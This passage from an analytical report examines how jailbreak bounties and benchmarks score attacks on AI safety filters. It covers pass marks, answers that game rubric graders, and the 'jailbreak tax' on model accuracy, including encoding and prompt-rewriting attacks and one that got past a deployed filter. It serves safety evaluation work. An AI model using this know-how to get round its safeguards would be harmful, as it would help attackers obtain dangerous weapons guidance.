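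Suppose an attack barely meets the 75% threshold of Timm and colleagues, getting full detail on 75% of steps and nothing useful on the others. Under the same model, the chance of completing one step is 72.5%, and the chance of finishing all ten is 4%. An attack can therefore succeed on most of a benchmark and still be of little use to a beginner with a long task, if its failures are spread at random over the steps.

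A jailbreak that gets exactly half the detail on all ten questions would meet Sharma and colleagues' pass mark and win the bounty, but under their own model it would give a person only a 0.1% chance of finishing ten steps. The low pass mark makes sense for a company that wants to hear about weaknesses early, but a pass is weak evidence that the attack would enable anyone to complete a real task.

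The model is deliberately simple. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real steps depend on one another and that people can ask again after a mistake. An attacker who is missing one step can look it up, try another jailbreak or switch to a different company's model. Someone with training may need help with only one or two steps, in which case a narrow jailbreak that covers them is dangerous even though it would fail the bounty. A jailbreak that gets nine of the ten answers could be nearly as dangerous as one that gets all ten, or almost harmless, depending on which answer is missing and how easily the attacker could get it elsewhere.

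Some of the lists also cover more than one task. Sharma and colleagues' ten questions concern four types of weapon, and Cunningham and colleagues describe their eight questions as covering various harmful categories. Someone with all the answers to either list would have parts of several projects. The biology lists may come closer to covering a single task, but nobody outside the programs can check.

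A benchmark can also include hundreds of requests, keep some hidden, and estimate how broadly an attack works, with a margin of error. Because it gives partial credit, a company can see whether its safeguards are improving before they stop every attack. The usual objection is that a benchmark mixes severe requests with mild ones, so an attack can get a high average on requests that barely matter. Researchers can reduce this problem by restricting a benchmark to dangerous subjects, as Timm and colleagues did.

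However, a benchmark that reports only average breadth doesn't show how many whole tasks an attack covers, because that also depends on where the failures are. Suppose an attack works on 80% of requests, and every task has ten steps. If the failures are spread independently, the attack covers all ten steps in 11% of tasks. If they are concentrated in certain tasks, it may cover every step in 80% of tasks and none in the rest. If every task contains two steps that it can't handle, it covers no task completely.

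Researchers could write many tasks, divide each into steps, and keep some tasks hidden while attackers work on the others. One test could then measure both the share of steps an attack covers in the hidden tasks and the share of hidden tasks it covers from start to finish. Writing and dividing up these tasks would take far more expert time than writing ten questions, and the complete lists of steps would themselves be dangerous.

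### Answers that pass without helping much

Sharma and colleagues read the most successful reports and found that participants had mostly exploited the grading instead of getting past the filters. Some answers scored well because they were very long, and others because they covered general science related to the question without addressing its harmful purpose. For one question, an unguarded answer scored 10 of 12 rubric points, so five were enough to pass. One submission scored eight without mentioning the dangerous substance, and Sharma and colleagues judged it less helpful for doing harm than an unguarded answer.

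A rubric counts how many expected topics appear in an answer. It doesn't easily show whether the topics fit together into instructions that someone could follow, and the grader may give a point for a topic even if the details are wrong. Some passes in the first bounty were therefore not real successes. These errors can't have hidden a universal jailbreak in that round, since nobody passed on all ten questions, but they could have inflated the number of reports that passed on more than six.

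Scores from tests with different pass marks aren't comparable, even if the questions are the same. In the bounty, Sharma and colleagues required half the detail of an unguarded answer, while their automated test required at least a quarter of its topics. In the later rounds, Cunningham and colleagues paid a small bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can also make the model worse at the task. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. Judging whether instructions for a weapon are any good takes rare expertise, so they used questions with known answers and made models refuse them. For example, they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse math problems, jailbroke it, and checked its answers. They define the tax as the share of accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

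jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The accuracy under the jailbreak counts only questions that the model answered, so a refusal doesn't add to the tax.

They tested eight kinds of attack on five sets of questions, and the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. On grade-school math, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model originally got 93.9% of problems right. The highest tax they report for that model with their simplest way of making it refuse is 91%, which would leave it with less than 9% right. They also reworded math problems to sound harmful, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's ordinary safety training would make it refuse. Two attacks got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with similar problems about unicorns and magic potions.

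Attacks with similar success rates often reduced the accuracy of the model's answers by very different amounts, a loss called the jailbreak tax. Two attacks can therefore look equally broad by their success rates on held-out requests, even when one gives useful answers and the other mostly gives wrong ones. Several attacks reduced accuracy little or not at all, so the loss comes from the particular attack rather than from getting around a refusal.

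Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger models didn't have a lower jailbreak tax. They compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the losses stayed high for most attacks. Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion a year later with newer models. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mainly in biology. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), and Claude Opus 4.6, at its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7% (7.1 points).

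The difference probably has a lot to do with the attacks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study encode the text, which weaker models often fail to decode. In a sample of transcripts, Opus 4.5 could read encodings that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and successful decoding was associated with correct answers. In the earlier study, some of the largest losses came from attacks that use another model to rewrite the prompt. A more capable model can overcome losses from encoding, but it can't recover part of a problem that the rewriting drops or muddles. The two studies also compared different sets of models, since one varied size within a single generation and the other covered several Claude models of different sizes and dates.

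Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for the answer with each jailbreak and kept the best score, because an attacker would do the same. This inflates the scores slightly, but it suits their aim of not underestimating what attackers can get.

The tax also varied with the type of question. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a set that mostly tests recall of biology. Zhu and colleagues call the link with reasoning suggestive because they had only five sets of questions. The small losses on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to longer work. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average.

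The attacks that work best against filters don't necessarily reduce the model's accuracy the most. The automated attack that got past Anthropic's deployed filter lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Cunningham and colleagues had found much larger losses with two attacks on Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the second attack left the model with little of its ability. Cunningham and colleagues warned at the time that attackers could probably find versions that reduce accuracy less.

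A small loss of capability adds up over a long task. In Sharma and colleagues' mathematical model, a person using an unguarded AI model has a 60% chance of finishing ten steps. If a jailbreak lowers the chance of completing each step by 2%, the total falls to 49%. A loss of 7.7% per step lowers it to 27%, and a loss of 33.1% to about 1%. These figures rest on the rough assumption that accuracy on multiple-choice questions equals success at practical steps. Zhu and colleagues recommend that companies not count on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe to release.
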